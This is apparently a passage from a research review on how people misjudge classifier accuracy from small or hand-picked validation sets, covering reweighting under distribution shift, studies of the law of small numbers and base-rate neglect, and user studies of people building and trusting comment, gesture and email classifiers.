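Software can also reweight examples by their measured features instead of by named kinds. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on a classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. When they changed only the mix of users, the reweighted estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for an estimate that assumed no change. They then simulated a database fault that set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The reweighted estimate was now off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 for the estimate that assumed no change, because reweighting treated active users with missing records as if they had stopped listening. Reweighting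 works only if inputs with the same measured features still have the same chance of each label. That condition would fail on a forum if a harmless phrase became a coded insult.

Weighting on the wrong categories can also leave most of the error. One of the surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, run by the US Census Bureau, adjusted for race and education and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May 2021. If respondents differ from non-respondents within each group, correcting the size of the groups doesn't help. A moderator who gave sarcastic comments the right weight but had chosen only obvious sarcasm would have the same problem.

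### Kinds of case the set lacks

Reweighting can't correct for a kind of comment that is missing from the validation set, because there is no measured accuracy to multiply by that kind's share. Suppose 200 of the forum's 10,000 comments are insults in a slang that the moderator didn't think to include. The filter could get all of them right or all of them wrong, and its score on the 20 comments would be the same. Overall accuracy could differ by only two percentage points between the two cases, but recall could differ by 40 points, because the 200 insults would be 40% of all the abuse.

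The football tweets are a real example. The collection contained almost no harmless tweets about football, so no set of weights could have revealed that the classifier would flag most of them. Someone has to find examples of the missing kind by reading the forum, thinking them up, or using a tool that suggests test cases. Random sampling from the forum will eventually turn up the slang, but if it appears in 2% of comments, a sample of 20 would miss it about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

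### Detecting a drop without new labels

Pouget and colleagues designed their "suitability filter" for users who have plenty of new data but no labels for it. It needs labelled examples from the original source and a representative unlabelled sample from deployment. The filter first uses some of the labelled examples to fit a small statistical model that estimates the chance that a prediction is correct. The model's inputs are classifier outputs such as confidence scores and the gap between the top two options. The filter then applies the model to the remaining labelled examples and to the new data. If a statistical test shows that the average estimate for the new data is no more than a chosen margin below the average for the labelled examples, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

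In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, the method never returned "suitable" when accuracy had dropped by more than three points, though it made some mistakes with smaller drops. On the toxic comments, where each test used comments mentioning a particular group, about 93% of its verdicts were correct.

The moderator could not get the same protection from 20 comments. The smallest group of images in these experiments had 666, and a language-model service may not provide the detailed outputs that the method uses. The method also covers only accuracy and does not address changes in prevalence, so it would not show the moderator that precision had fallen from 90% to 32%.

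Pouget and colleagues' estimates also depend on confidence scores keeping their meaning on new data, as does any rule that uses those scores to decide when a classifier should abstain. On the satellite images, the estimated accuracy for new data was often too high. Pouget and colleagues show that their method can't guarantee a limit on wrong "suitable" verdicts unless the size of this error is known. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows, for a related problem, that unlabelled inputs can reveal that the data have changed but can't certify how a classifier performs without assumptions about the type of change. A labelled sample from deployment can certify performance without those assumptions. Pouget and colleagues advise a classifier's owner to label a small sample of a user's data from time to time and adjust the margin accordingly.

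## How people reason from small and biased samples

The moderator could use statistics to work out how little 20 hand-picked comments prove, but few moderators will do the calculations. Psychologists have studied how people draw conclusions from samples without such calculations since at least the 1960s. Participants in those studies answered questions about coins, births and strangers, not classifiers, so the results suggest what the moderator might do but don't establish it.

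### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (first published in 1971), Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at two psychology meetings to imagine an experiment with 20 participants whose result was statistically significant, with a z-score (the size of the result in standard errors) of 2.23. They then asked how likely a second group of ten people would be to give a significant result by itself on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

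A coin toss would be a better guess. Even if the first group showed the exact size of the effect, half as many participants would give an expected z-score of 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58. The test requires 1.645, so the second group would fall short slightly more than half the time. Only nine of 84 researchers gave a figure between 40% and 60%, according to Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*

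The "law of small numbers" is an ironic name for the belief that even a small random sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. People who hold this belief overestimate how reliably results will repeat. A survey of research psychologists found that they held the belief despite their statistical training.

Kahneman and Tversky's *Subjective Probability* (1972) introduced a problem about a town with two hospitals. The larger has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. Half of all babies are boys, but the percentage varies from day to day. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days? Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reports the answers of 95 undergraduates: 21 chose the larger hospital, 21 chose the smaller, and 53 thought the two would be about the same, within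 5% of each other.

The correct answer is the smaller hospital. With exactly 15 births a day, chance alone would produce more than 60% boys on about 55 days a year, compared with about 25 days a year with 45 births a day.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the mistake to the "representativeness heuristic", in which people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population. People making this judgment consider the percentage of boys but not the number of births. In another task, participants judged a group of men equally likely to average more than six feet in height whether it had 10, 100 or 1,000 members.

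Bishop and colleagues gave 100 people with a background in science or social science a quiz that included six questions on sample size, each with four options. A fifth of them got none right, about as many as would by guessing (0.75⁶ ≈ 18%), and only two people got more than four right. The participants then played a game in which they watched data from two groups build up, from 10 points per group to 320, and decided when they had seen enough to say whether the groups differed. They improved at the game over 80 rounds, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples, but their scores on a second version of the quiz were no better. An earlier study that Bishop and colleagues cite found that training helped, though with broader questions, such as whether a girl who scores twice in her first football match will be her team's top scorer.

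### Strength and weight

Neglecting sample size can make people too confident or not confident enough. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much it should count). In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. In a sample, strength is the proportion and weight is the sample size. Griffin and Tversky argue that people focus mainly on strength, so they are overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot of weight. Their article was published in 1992, but Tversky (1990), *Decision Under Conflict*, includes an earlier manuscript with the experiments.

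In one study, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side it favours. They saw the results of 12 series of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that the coin favours heads are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. Only this difference matters, so five heads in five spins is as strong evidence as 19 heads in 33.

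| Heads | Spins | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 9 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 17 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 33 | 88% | 60% |

Across all 12 series, strength influenced the answers nearly six times as much as weight did, when the two should have had equal influence. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) found a similar pair of errors about coin flips in experiments with financial incentives. Participants overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would come close to an even split.

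Another experiment in Tversky's report complicates the prediction for classifiers. Fifty students judged which of two types of coin had produced a series of 12 spins. In one version the types landed heads 60% and 50% of the time, and in the other 60% and 25%. If seven of the 12 spins were heads, the probability that the coin was the 60% type is 54% in the first version and 95% in the second, because a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time rarely produces seven heads in 12 spins. The students' median answers were 55% and 65%. They apparently judged how well the spins fitted the 60% coin and gave little thought to how well they fitted the other coin.

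A moderator could make the same mistake by noticing that 18 out of 20 is the score expected from a filter that is 90% accurate, without considering how likely a less accurate filter would be to get the same score. Suppose the 20 comments are a random sample and the filter is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. The score then raises the probability that the filter is 90% accurate to about 99%. If the alternative is 80% accuracy instead of 60%, that probability rises to only 68%. Someone who ignored the alternative would give much the same answer in both cases, and could be too cautious in the first and too confident in the second.

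### When people do respond to sample size

Jacob Bernoulli, who formulated the first law of large numbers, wrote to Leibniz that even the stupidest man knows by instinct that more observations make a conclusion more certain. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) argue in *Intuitions About Sample Size* that people do have this instinct, and that earlier studies got conflicting results because they used two different kinds of question.

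Some questions are about how close a single sample is likely to be to the truth. In one version of the hospital problem, people judge which hospital is more likely to have over 60% boys among its births on one day. People can answer this using only the intuition that larger samples are more accurate, since a sample with over 60% boys is far from the true proportion. The original problem is about 365 daily samples at each hospital, so the answer depends on how widely those samples spread around 50%. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer argue that the intuition doesn't extend to that spread.

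They collected 35 studies in which participants chose between the larger sample, the smaller sample and no difference. In the six studies on single samples, the median share of correct answers was 76% (range 56% to 87%). In the 29 on repeated samples, the median was 33% (range 7% to 59%); random choice would also give 33%.

The contrast is large, but the review had few studies of the easier kind, and only one of the 35 was designed to test the distinction. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also report an article that found no difference between one pair of such questions, but they left it out of the 35 because it compared three sample sizes. The response options affect scores too, since the share of correct answers to repeated-sample questions rises by more than 30 points when participants can't answer "the same".

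If the distinction holds, the moderator probably knows that 200 comments would be a better check than 20, but that doesn't help much in interpreting the result from 20. For that, the moderator would need to know how often a filter with 80% accuracy gets 18 or more of 20 right by luck (about 21% of the time), which is a question about repeated samples.

### Samples that misrepresent the population

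Neglecting sample size would matter less if the moderator allowed for having picked the comments by hand. An experiment published by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett in 1980 gives reason to doubt that people make such allowances, even when warned. Participants read a story about one woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, some learned that she was typical of people on welfare, others learned that she was atypical, and a control group learned neither. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that the story made attitudes towards welfare less positive whether people believed she was typical or atypical.

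The story influenced participants in the atypical group even though they had the information they needed to discount it. However, the experiment measured attitudes, and a vivid story can change how people feel about a subject without changing their estimate of how common such cases are. A list of 20 forum comments is also less vivid than a life story.

Klaus Fiedler offers a more general explanation in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000). People can't observe most properties of the world directly, so they infer them from samples drawn from their surroundings or from memory. Things that are nearby, striking or already the focus of attention are more likely to enter the sample. On Fiedler's account, people may use the sample quite accurately, but they can't recognise how the sampling process shaped it or correct for that, so the bias carries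 over into their judgement.

The moderator's check shows how this could happen. The moderator chose ten abusive and ten acceptable comments, selecting cases by the outcome the filter is supposed to predict, which Fiedler calls criterion sampling. Nine of the filter's ten flags were right. A moderator who concludes that 90% of flags are right has described the set correctly, but the figure for the forum is 32%. The two figures differ because the moderator decided how much abuse the set would contain.

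Peter Juslin and colleagues similarly describe people as "naive intuitive statisticians", who accurately summarise the cases they have met but assume that the summary also holds for the population. If the sample is random, this assumption gives estimates of a proportion that are right on average. But it tends to make estimates of variability too low, because small samples tend to show less spread than the population they come from. People who use a few remembered cases to estimate a range for an unknown quantity will therefore tend to make the range too narrow.

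If Fiedler and Juslin are right, giving the moderator a random sample would improve their judgement more than teaching them statistics would. But someone who believes in the law of small numbers would still read too much into a random sample of 20.

### Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is, before considering evidence about a particular case. For the filter, it is the prevalence of abuse. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which participants read short descriptions of people supposedly picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants believed the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others the reverse. For any description, the odds that it belonged to an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high for the first set of participants as for the second, but both sets gave essentially the same probabilities.

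One description, of a married man of 30 with high ability whose colleagues liked him, contained nothing useful. Participants put the probability that he was an engineer at 50% in both conditions. When they had no description, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, depending on the condition.

Other experiments suggest that people underweight base rates but don't ignore them. In a study from Tversky's report, 40 students were told how likely each type of coin was to favour heads, then judged coins after ten spins. When that probability was 10% and seven spins came up heads, the correct probability that the coin favoured heads was 36%, but the median answer was 60%. Across the whole study, the base rate influenced answers less than half as much as the spins did.

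Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), propose that over-reliance, or accepting a classifier's label when it is wrong, can be a form of base-rate neglect. They treat the label as evidence that the user should combine with the prior probability, using the same formula that gives precision from recall, false-alarm rate and prevalence. A user who leaves out the prior will mistake the classifier's general reliability for the probability that this label is right.

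This can happen because users assume that both labels were equally likely to begin with, or because they confuse recall with precision. For the moderator's filter, either mistake would lead them to expect 90% of flags to be right. A researcher could tell the mistakes apart by using a filter with 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate. Users who assumed equal chances would then expect 75% of flags to be right, while users who confused the two measures would still expect 90%. The correct figure at 5% prevalence would be 14%.

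Mikhaylova and colleagues also sketch an interface that might help, though they have not tested it on users. It first asks for the user's own answer and its probability, then shows the classifier's answer with its recall and false-alarm rate and calculates a combined probability. The result would be reliable only if the starting probability were sensible. A moderator who took the starting probability from the validation set would enter 50% and get the same misleading 90%. The moderator would have used a base rate, but one from a biased sample. Fiedler suggests that some apparent base-rate neglect arises from such samples.

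### Predictions for 18 correct out of 20

The moderator knows more about forum comments than the students knew about foreign coins, but that may not make the moderator more cautious. Tversky describes a study with Chip Heath in which people who considered themselves experts on either football or politics predicted the results of games and elections, then ranked bets they had judged equally likely to win. They preferred betting on their predictions in their own field to a lottery, and preferred the lottery to betting on their predictions in the other field. The lottery would have won about 70% of the time, and the predictions in their own field only about 60%. A moderator's familiarity with the comments could similarly encourage them to act on a doubtful estimate.

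Each account leads to a different prediction about someone who has just seen a classifier correctly label 18 of 20 comments they chose themselves. These predictions still need to be tested, because none of the experiments above involved a classifier.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of small numbers | The person expects a second, random set of 20 to score about the same | The person expects a wide range of scores |
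| Strength over weight | 5 out of 5 would inspire more confidence than 18 out of 20 | 18 out of 20 inspires more confidence |
| Intuition limited to single samples | The person prefers a check on 200 comments but can't judge how often an 80% filter would score 18 by luck | The person judges both well, or neither |
| Accurate use of a biased sample | The person expects about 90% accuracy on the forum, despite having picked the comments | The person lowers the estimate without a prompt |
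| Generalising from atypical cases | A warning that the comments are atypical makes little difference | The warning lowers the estimate substantially |
| Base-rate neglect | The person expects about 90% of flags to be right, even after learning that 5% of comments are abusive | The estimate falls most of the way to 32% |

The first two rows have statistical benchmarks. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand and both sets of comments are random samples, a filter that classified 18 of 20 comments correctly has about a 31% chance of classifying 16 or fewer correctly in the next 20. Five correct out of five is weaker evidence of high accuracy than 18 out of 20, because the exact 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 48% to 100% for the smaller set and 68% to 99% for the larger one.

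An experiment could separate neglect of sample size from neglect of sampling bias by giving some people 20 randomly chosen comments and letting others choose their own. If people only fail to correct for how they chose the comments, the group given random comments should make estimates that are right on average. If people also believe in the law of small numbers, that group should still be too confident in its estimates.

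## How people judge a classifier they built themselves

A moderator who has built a filter has seen it make mistakes and can try new comments on it at any time. Studies of people in this position suggest that they can notice when a classifier is failing if they watch what it does with realistic inputs, but many look only at a score.

### Accuracy as the only measure

In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues studied how people with no formal training in machine learning build models for their own use. They interviewed 14 such people and ten consultants some of them had hired. The projects included sorting bug reports, answering questions about company policy and predicting when machines would need maintenance. Another 98 people answered an online survey that asked them to describe a recent project in detail.

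Most of these people considered the job finished once the model's percentage accuracy was "good enough", and almost all treated that percentage as the only measure of success. None mentioned overfitting or asked how the model would perform on new data. Several put a model into use because its accuracy "looked good". None of the 14 interviewees expressed any doubt that their model was valid, and they trusted its results more than their consultants did. The consultants expected models to go wrong for no obvious reason. They built checks into each stage of the work and monitored a model's performance for weeks after it went into use.

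The moderator's filter classifies 90% of the forum's comments correctly, but two out of three of its flags are wrong, so someone who looks only at accuracy would miss its main fault. Yang and colleagues also found that non-experts tend to choose test cases only from the class they want to find. A moderator who tested the filter on 20 abusive comments would learn something about its recall but nothing about its false alarms, because even a filter that removed every comment on the forum would score 20 out of 20.

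Ignoring unseen data did no harm in some of these projects. One developer trained a model to recognise household sounds, such as the "ding" of a microwave. It worked only in his own home, but he didn't need it anywhere else, and the sounds there came from the same appliances as the training data. An artist who made wearable robots said the algorithm didn't have to be perfect for the work to succeed. Other people built models only to find out which factors mattered in data they already had, and never meant to apply the models to new cases.

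These non-experts were also unlike most forum moderators. Yang and colleagues defined non-experts as people without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. Most participants were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program at all. The researchers advertised the survey on two Reddit boards for machine-learning hobbyists and on mailing lists at a large technology company and two universities.

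The evidence is also self-reported, and people who don't mention unseen data when describing a project may still have thought about it. Yang and colleagues did not test the models or ask anyone to predict how a model would perform on new cases, so the study shows what these builders paid attention to but can't show how far their confidence exceeded the models' real performance.

### A cellist and a misleading score

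In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) observed musicians who could judge a model by a score or by trying it out. Their software, the Wekinator, learns to respond to physical gestures. The user demonstrates and labels a gesture, and the program usually trains within a few seconds. The user can then make new gestures and hear or see the response, which Fiebrink and colleagues call direct evaluation.

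The score came from cross-validation, a way of estimating accuracy from the training examples alone. If the moderator had 20 labelled comments, the program might divide them into five groups of four. It would train on 16 comments and test on the other four, then repeat this until each group had served once as the test. The cross-validation score is the average of the five results. Memorising the training comments doesn't raise the score, because the program tests each version of the classifier only on comments left out of its training. But all 20 comments come from the same collection, so if the moderator chose or labelled them badly, the test comments have the same faults as the training comments.

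Fiebrink and colleagues ran three studies. Seven composers used the software over ten weeks, mostly to create new instruments. In a university course, 21 students each built both a classifier that triggered sounds and an instrument that they controlled continuously by gesture. A professional cellist used a bow fitted with sensors and built eight classifiers to recognise features of her playing, such as the bow's speed and direction.

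The composers never used cross-validation. On average, the students used it once per task and evaluated models directly 4.8 times. The five students who commented on cross-validation treated a high score as reliable evidence that a model was performing well.

The cellist had to try out every version of a classifier and rate it from 1 to 10. After the study, Fiebrink and colleagues took the six classifiers that she had trained at least three times, calculated each version's cross-validation accuracy and compared it with her rating.

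| What the classifier recognised | Correlation between the cellist's rating and cross-validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bow direction | −0.74 |
| Horizontal position | −0.59 |
| On or off the string | −0.50 |
| Vertical position | −0.44 |
| Speed | 0.65 |
| Articulation (style of stroke) | 0.93 |

For four of the six classifiers, she tended to prefer versions with lower scores. Some of the training sets for these four were easy to learn but wrong. In an early set for horizontal position, every example of one class had the wrong label. The program could learn the wrong labels as easily as the right ones, so the classifier scored well but was useless.

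In the other three cases, the cellist had probably varied something else along with the feature she was trying to teach, such as which string she played. A classifier could then tell the classes apart by the string and still do well in cross-validation, because the held-out examples had the same link between string and class. The classifier that learned to associate football with abuse had a similar fault. The cellist discovered these problems by playing, corrected the examples, and eventually rated all four classifiers 10.

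The correlations are weak evidence because they come from one musician and include any classifier with at least three versions. With only three versions, a correlation at least as strong as −0.74 in either direction would occur by chance almost half the time. Her ratings also reflected more than accuracy. She wanted the label to switch cleanly at some point during a stroke instead of jumping back and forth, and she disliked correct labels that came with low confidence. But the mislabelled class is a clear example of a fault that cross-validation can't detect, however common such faults are.

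### Why the cellist could test her classifier and most people can't

The cellist could produce a new test case by moving her bow. The classifiers were for her own playing, so these test cases came from the same source as the deployment data. She also knew the correct label for each one, because she had made the gesture on purpose.

The moderator can usually tell whether a comment is abusive but can't invent a realistic set of comments, because other people write the real ones. Making up 20 insults would test the filter only on the kinds of abuse the moderator can think of. To get something like the cellist's test, the moderator would have to label a fresh sample of real posts. People sorting their own email are better placed, since their inbox already contains real messages.

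Musicians can also adapt to a classifier's weaknesses. Twelve of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use after a model failed to work as they wanted or did something unexpectedly useful. Users practised gestures that gave good results and didn't care what a model did with gestures they would never perform. Adapting can make a favourable judgement more accurate, because the user stops giving the classifier inputs it handles badly. Forum users have no reason to avoid inputs that a filter handles badly, and some will reword their insults to get past it.

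The same difference affects the choice of training examples. Ten students said they had learned to provide data that expressed their intentions more clearly, for instance by exaggerating a movement. That works for an instrument, because the performer can exaggerate on stage too. A moderator who kept only blatant insults as examples would get a better score, but the filter would never have been given a borderline comment.

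### Fifteen minutes with labels, rules and prompts

The 37 non-programmers who built comment filters for Wang and colleagues were closer to the moderator's position. The researchers scored each filter every 30 seconds on the 100 comments its builder had labelled, so their results show how the filters changed over the 15 minutes. The table shows how far prompts led the other two methods on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

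| Lead of prompts over | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, F1 score | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.141 |
| Rules, F1 score | 0.155 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
| Labels, recall | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Rules, recall | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.232 |

Prompts outperformed rules almost from the start. On average, people writing prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. The gap then narrowed slightly because the recall of the rules kept rising throughout the session.

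Precision did not improve in the same way. With prompts, it rose a little in the first two minutes, slipped back and then levelled off. With rules, it fell during the first five minutes and stayed at the lower level. With labels, it rose quickly but started so low that it finished 9.7 percentage points below precision with rules.

How participants revised their filters helps explain this. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of narrowing existing ones, and they found narrowing a category harder than adding one. A filter removed any comment that matched at least one category, so a new category could remove more abuse but could not stop another category from removing an acceptable comment.

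The study doesn't show whether participants noticed that their filters had stopped improving. At the end of each session they spent three minutes looking at the filter's results on their 100 comments, then answered questions about effort, usability and how well they understood the filter. Wang and colleagues didn't ask participants to estimate its accuracy, and by then participants had already seen the results. Had they asked before those three minutes, they could have compared each person's estimate with the measured accuracy.

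Participants' stated preferences among the three methods did not match the F1 scores. They did not rate prompts significantly better at meeting their needs, and they had no clear favorite when they ranked the methods for real use. This doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged the filters, because average accuracy was about the same for all three methods, and some participants cared more about keeping harmless comments than about catching every bad one. Others liked rules because they could see exactly why the filter had removed a comment.

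But individual failures also affected their opinions. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into a prompt as an example, and the filter still let that comment through. Wang and colleagues report that such baffling behaviour made people less confident in using language models for moderation, even though the prompts performed at least as well as the other methods.

### Revising a prompt without labelled examples

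Those participants had a set of labelled comments because the experiment required one. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) gave 20 people a spreadsheet tool for labelling data with a language model and let them revise their prompts over several rounds, with no hand-labelled examples to measure progress against. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy of the labels.

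With only 20 participants, the true proportion whose prompts would improve could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. Still, people presumably revise a prompt because they expect it to get better, and for 11 of the 20 it did not. Automatic prompt-writing software also struggled when only a few correct labels were available.

Earlier research may explain why. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), J. D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied how non-experts write prompts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people often designed prompts opportunistically and struggled to make systematic progress. In a related study of chatbot design, people could often achieve about 80% of what they wanted but had great difficulty with the rest.

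In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues similarly saw that people refining a prompt often focused on a few comments the filter had got wrong and reworded the prompt until the filter labelled those correctly. Someone working this way sees one fix after another succeed, but won't know whether the new wording changed the labels of other comments unless they check those comments again.

The moderator's 20 labelled comments would give some protection only against a rewrite that made the filter much worse. Most revisions of a working prompt probably have smaller effects.

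### Satisfied users and ten test emails

*BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that helps people build classifiers by having them answer questions. In the study, 30 people each built a classifier to separate important from unimportant emails in their own inbox. A language model generated three questions about each of ten training emails, then used the person's answers, labels and explanations to write a description of each class. Each person also labelled ten emails for validation and ten for a final test. Each person's 30 emails came from their most recent 100, so they probably resembled future mail more closely than the moderator's hand-picked comments resemble the forum.

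The classifiers labelled 90% of the 300 test emails correctly. A language model that used only people's own descriptions of the classes labelled 67% correctly, or 71% when the software summarised long emails first. Labelling every email unimportant would have been nearly as accurate as the language model without summaries, since 64% of all the emails in the study were unimportant.

On average, participants rated the experience of using the tool 8.6 out of 10 and their likelihood of using the classifier in future 4.6 out of 5. They all believed that their final descriptions were more accurate than their original ones, and the measured improvement of about 20 points supports this. But the published accuracy figures combine all 30 participants, so we can't tell from them whether any one person's description got worse, or whether that person would have noticed.

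Bohra and colleagues do not report asking anyone to estimate their classifier's accuracy. A score on ten emails would have been a poor guide to it. If all 30 classifiers had a true accuracy of 90%, about ten would still get a perfect score by chance, and about two would get seven or fewer emails right. People who saw a perfect score would have reason to think their classifier was excellent, while those who saw seven or fewer might give up on one that was just as good.

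Bohra and colleagues warn in the paper's ethics statement that users without machine-learning expertise may be unable to judge a classifier's quality and may rely on it always being right, particularly if the validation set is small and unrepresentative. They expect real versions of the tool to let the classifier abstain. They did not test whether users make these mistakes or whether abstention would help.

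There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people who had just built a classifier estimated its accuracy on new cases before seeing the result. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues compared people's ratings of two filters with the filters' measured performance.

### Rating a filter you helped to improve

The experiment tested Promptimizer, the method behind the Puffin tool for YouTube creators. Sixteen students who used social media took part. Half chose to look for political hate speech, and half chose to look for comments in which people shared detailed knowledge of food and culture. They labelled 200 comments as they interpreted the task, and the researchers kept 100 of these for the final test.

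Each participant then compared two ways of improving the same initial filter. In three rounds with Promptimizer, they could choose a mistake to fix, review a group of similar mistakes or edit the description themselves. In the other condition, an algorithm revised the prompt for three rounds using their labels but no other input from them, and they looked over the result.

All 16 preferred Promptimizer, and on average they rated it significantly more effective at improving the filter. On the 100 test comments, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two finished filters (F1 scores of 0.756 with Promptimizer and 0.749 without it).

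These published averages contain an error. An F1 score can't be higher than the average of precision and recall, but the reported F1 score for the Promptimizer filters is higher than 0.658, the average of their reported precision (0.717) and recall (0.599). Some of the columns may have the wrong headings. Swapped headings wouldn't change the main finding, because the two methods differ by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any of the four reported measures.

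Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, and that 100 comments were too few to show the benefit. They also say they can't rule out that a few memorable examples shaped the ratings, or that people favoured the filter they had steered. Participants knew which filter that was, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The later field study with ten creators provides less evidence on this point because it recorded only how well the creators thought their filters performed. Every other day they reviewed comments that the filters had caught, which reveals false alarms but not the comments a filter missed. They did identify some real weaknesses. For example, one creator found that a filter for irrelevant comments was largely ineffective because the software had no information about the video.

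### Does building a classifier create trust?

The consultants whom Yang and colleagues interviewed believed that clients trusted a model more when they helped build it. To build trust, the consultants showed clients each new version, regularly reported what they had learned from the data, and kept the algorithms explainable even when this made the models perform worse. Yang and colleagues thought the idea was important enough to need testing, but they could not test it with their interviews. The clients who took part were also better informed about their models, and their models were easier to understand.

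The consultants are hard to explain under this theory, because they had built models too but trusted the results less than their clients did. Their training and experience of failure would explain that difference better than having built a model.

Doing the task by hand may also make people more sceptical. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who have sorted comments themselves often question whether a model is accurate enough to replace a human expert. This observation comes from working with research teams, and the paper gives no figures for it.

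*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment on part of this question. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and included 18 errors across the 90 images. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

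About half the participants corrected the system by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. They believed it would learn from their corrections, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated itself. The others only marked each image as right or wrong and had no reason to think their answers would affect the system. After each round, everyone estimated how accurate the system was.

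The people who made corrections gave lower accuracy estimates and reported less trust, although both groups had seen the same number of errors. The effect was small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. It was much the same whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant. The researchers had expected corrections to increase trust when the system improved afterwards, because earlier studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their views.

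Participants could still tell whether the system was getting better or worse. Those who saw it improve gave much higher ratings for change than those who saw it get worse, whether or not they had made corrections. A change of 20 percentage points was apparently large enough to notice without statistics. In the Promptimizer experiment, the measured difference was close to zero, so people had less evidence to judge by and may have relied more on their sense of having helped.

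Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting errors made them more memorable, since fixing a box takes more effort than confirming a correct one. Annoyance at the extra work could also explain the result. Either way, the result contradicts a general claim that any involvement increases trust. It may not apply to people who build a classifier themselves, because these participants had not chosen the task, supplied the first examples or written any instructions. They also had to correct every error, while Promptimizer's users could pick the mistakes that mattered to them and choose between suggested changes.

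To isolate the effect of having built a classifier, researchers could give each finished classifier to a second person, who would see the same examples, scores and mistakes as the builder. Both would then estimate how many of the next 100 inputs the classifier would label correctly. The task would have to be one where two people usually agree on the right label, such as spam detection. If builders gave higher estimates than the people who received their classifiers, authorship would be the likely cause.

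People may also choose to use a classifier they don't consider very accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), which found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. Six of the ten YouTube creators wanted to keep using Puffin after the study. Most of the others said they received too few comments to need it.

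## How people judge a classifier they are given

Many moderators use a filter that someone else built, and they haven't seen the errors it made during development. They may have two figures to judge it by. The stated accuracy comes from the supplier and is usually measured on held-out data. The observed accuracy is the share of correct labels among the cases the moderator has worked through. In most experiments on how people use such figures, participants answer a question, see a classifier's answer and can then change their own. Researchers record how often participants follow the classifier, which depends on how accurate they think it is and how good they think they are at the task.

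### A stated figure and 20 observed cases

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments with online workers. In the largest, 1,994 workers read about real speed-dating participants, including what they valued in a partner and how they had rated their date. The workers predicted whether each participant would want to see the date again, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. After 20 of these tasks, they saw their own accuracy and the model's, then did 20 more.

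Yin and colleagues told some participants at the start that a model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on "a large data set", and gave others no figure. The figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases. All four models made the same predictions on the 40 events in the experiment. The model was right on 16 of the first 20 events for everyone, so differences between the groups could come only from the stated figure.

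The table gives the share of the variation between people that the stated accuracy accounted for.

| Measure | Before seeing 80% | After seeing 80% |
|---|---|---|
| How often final answers matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

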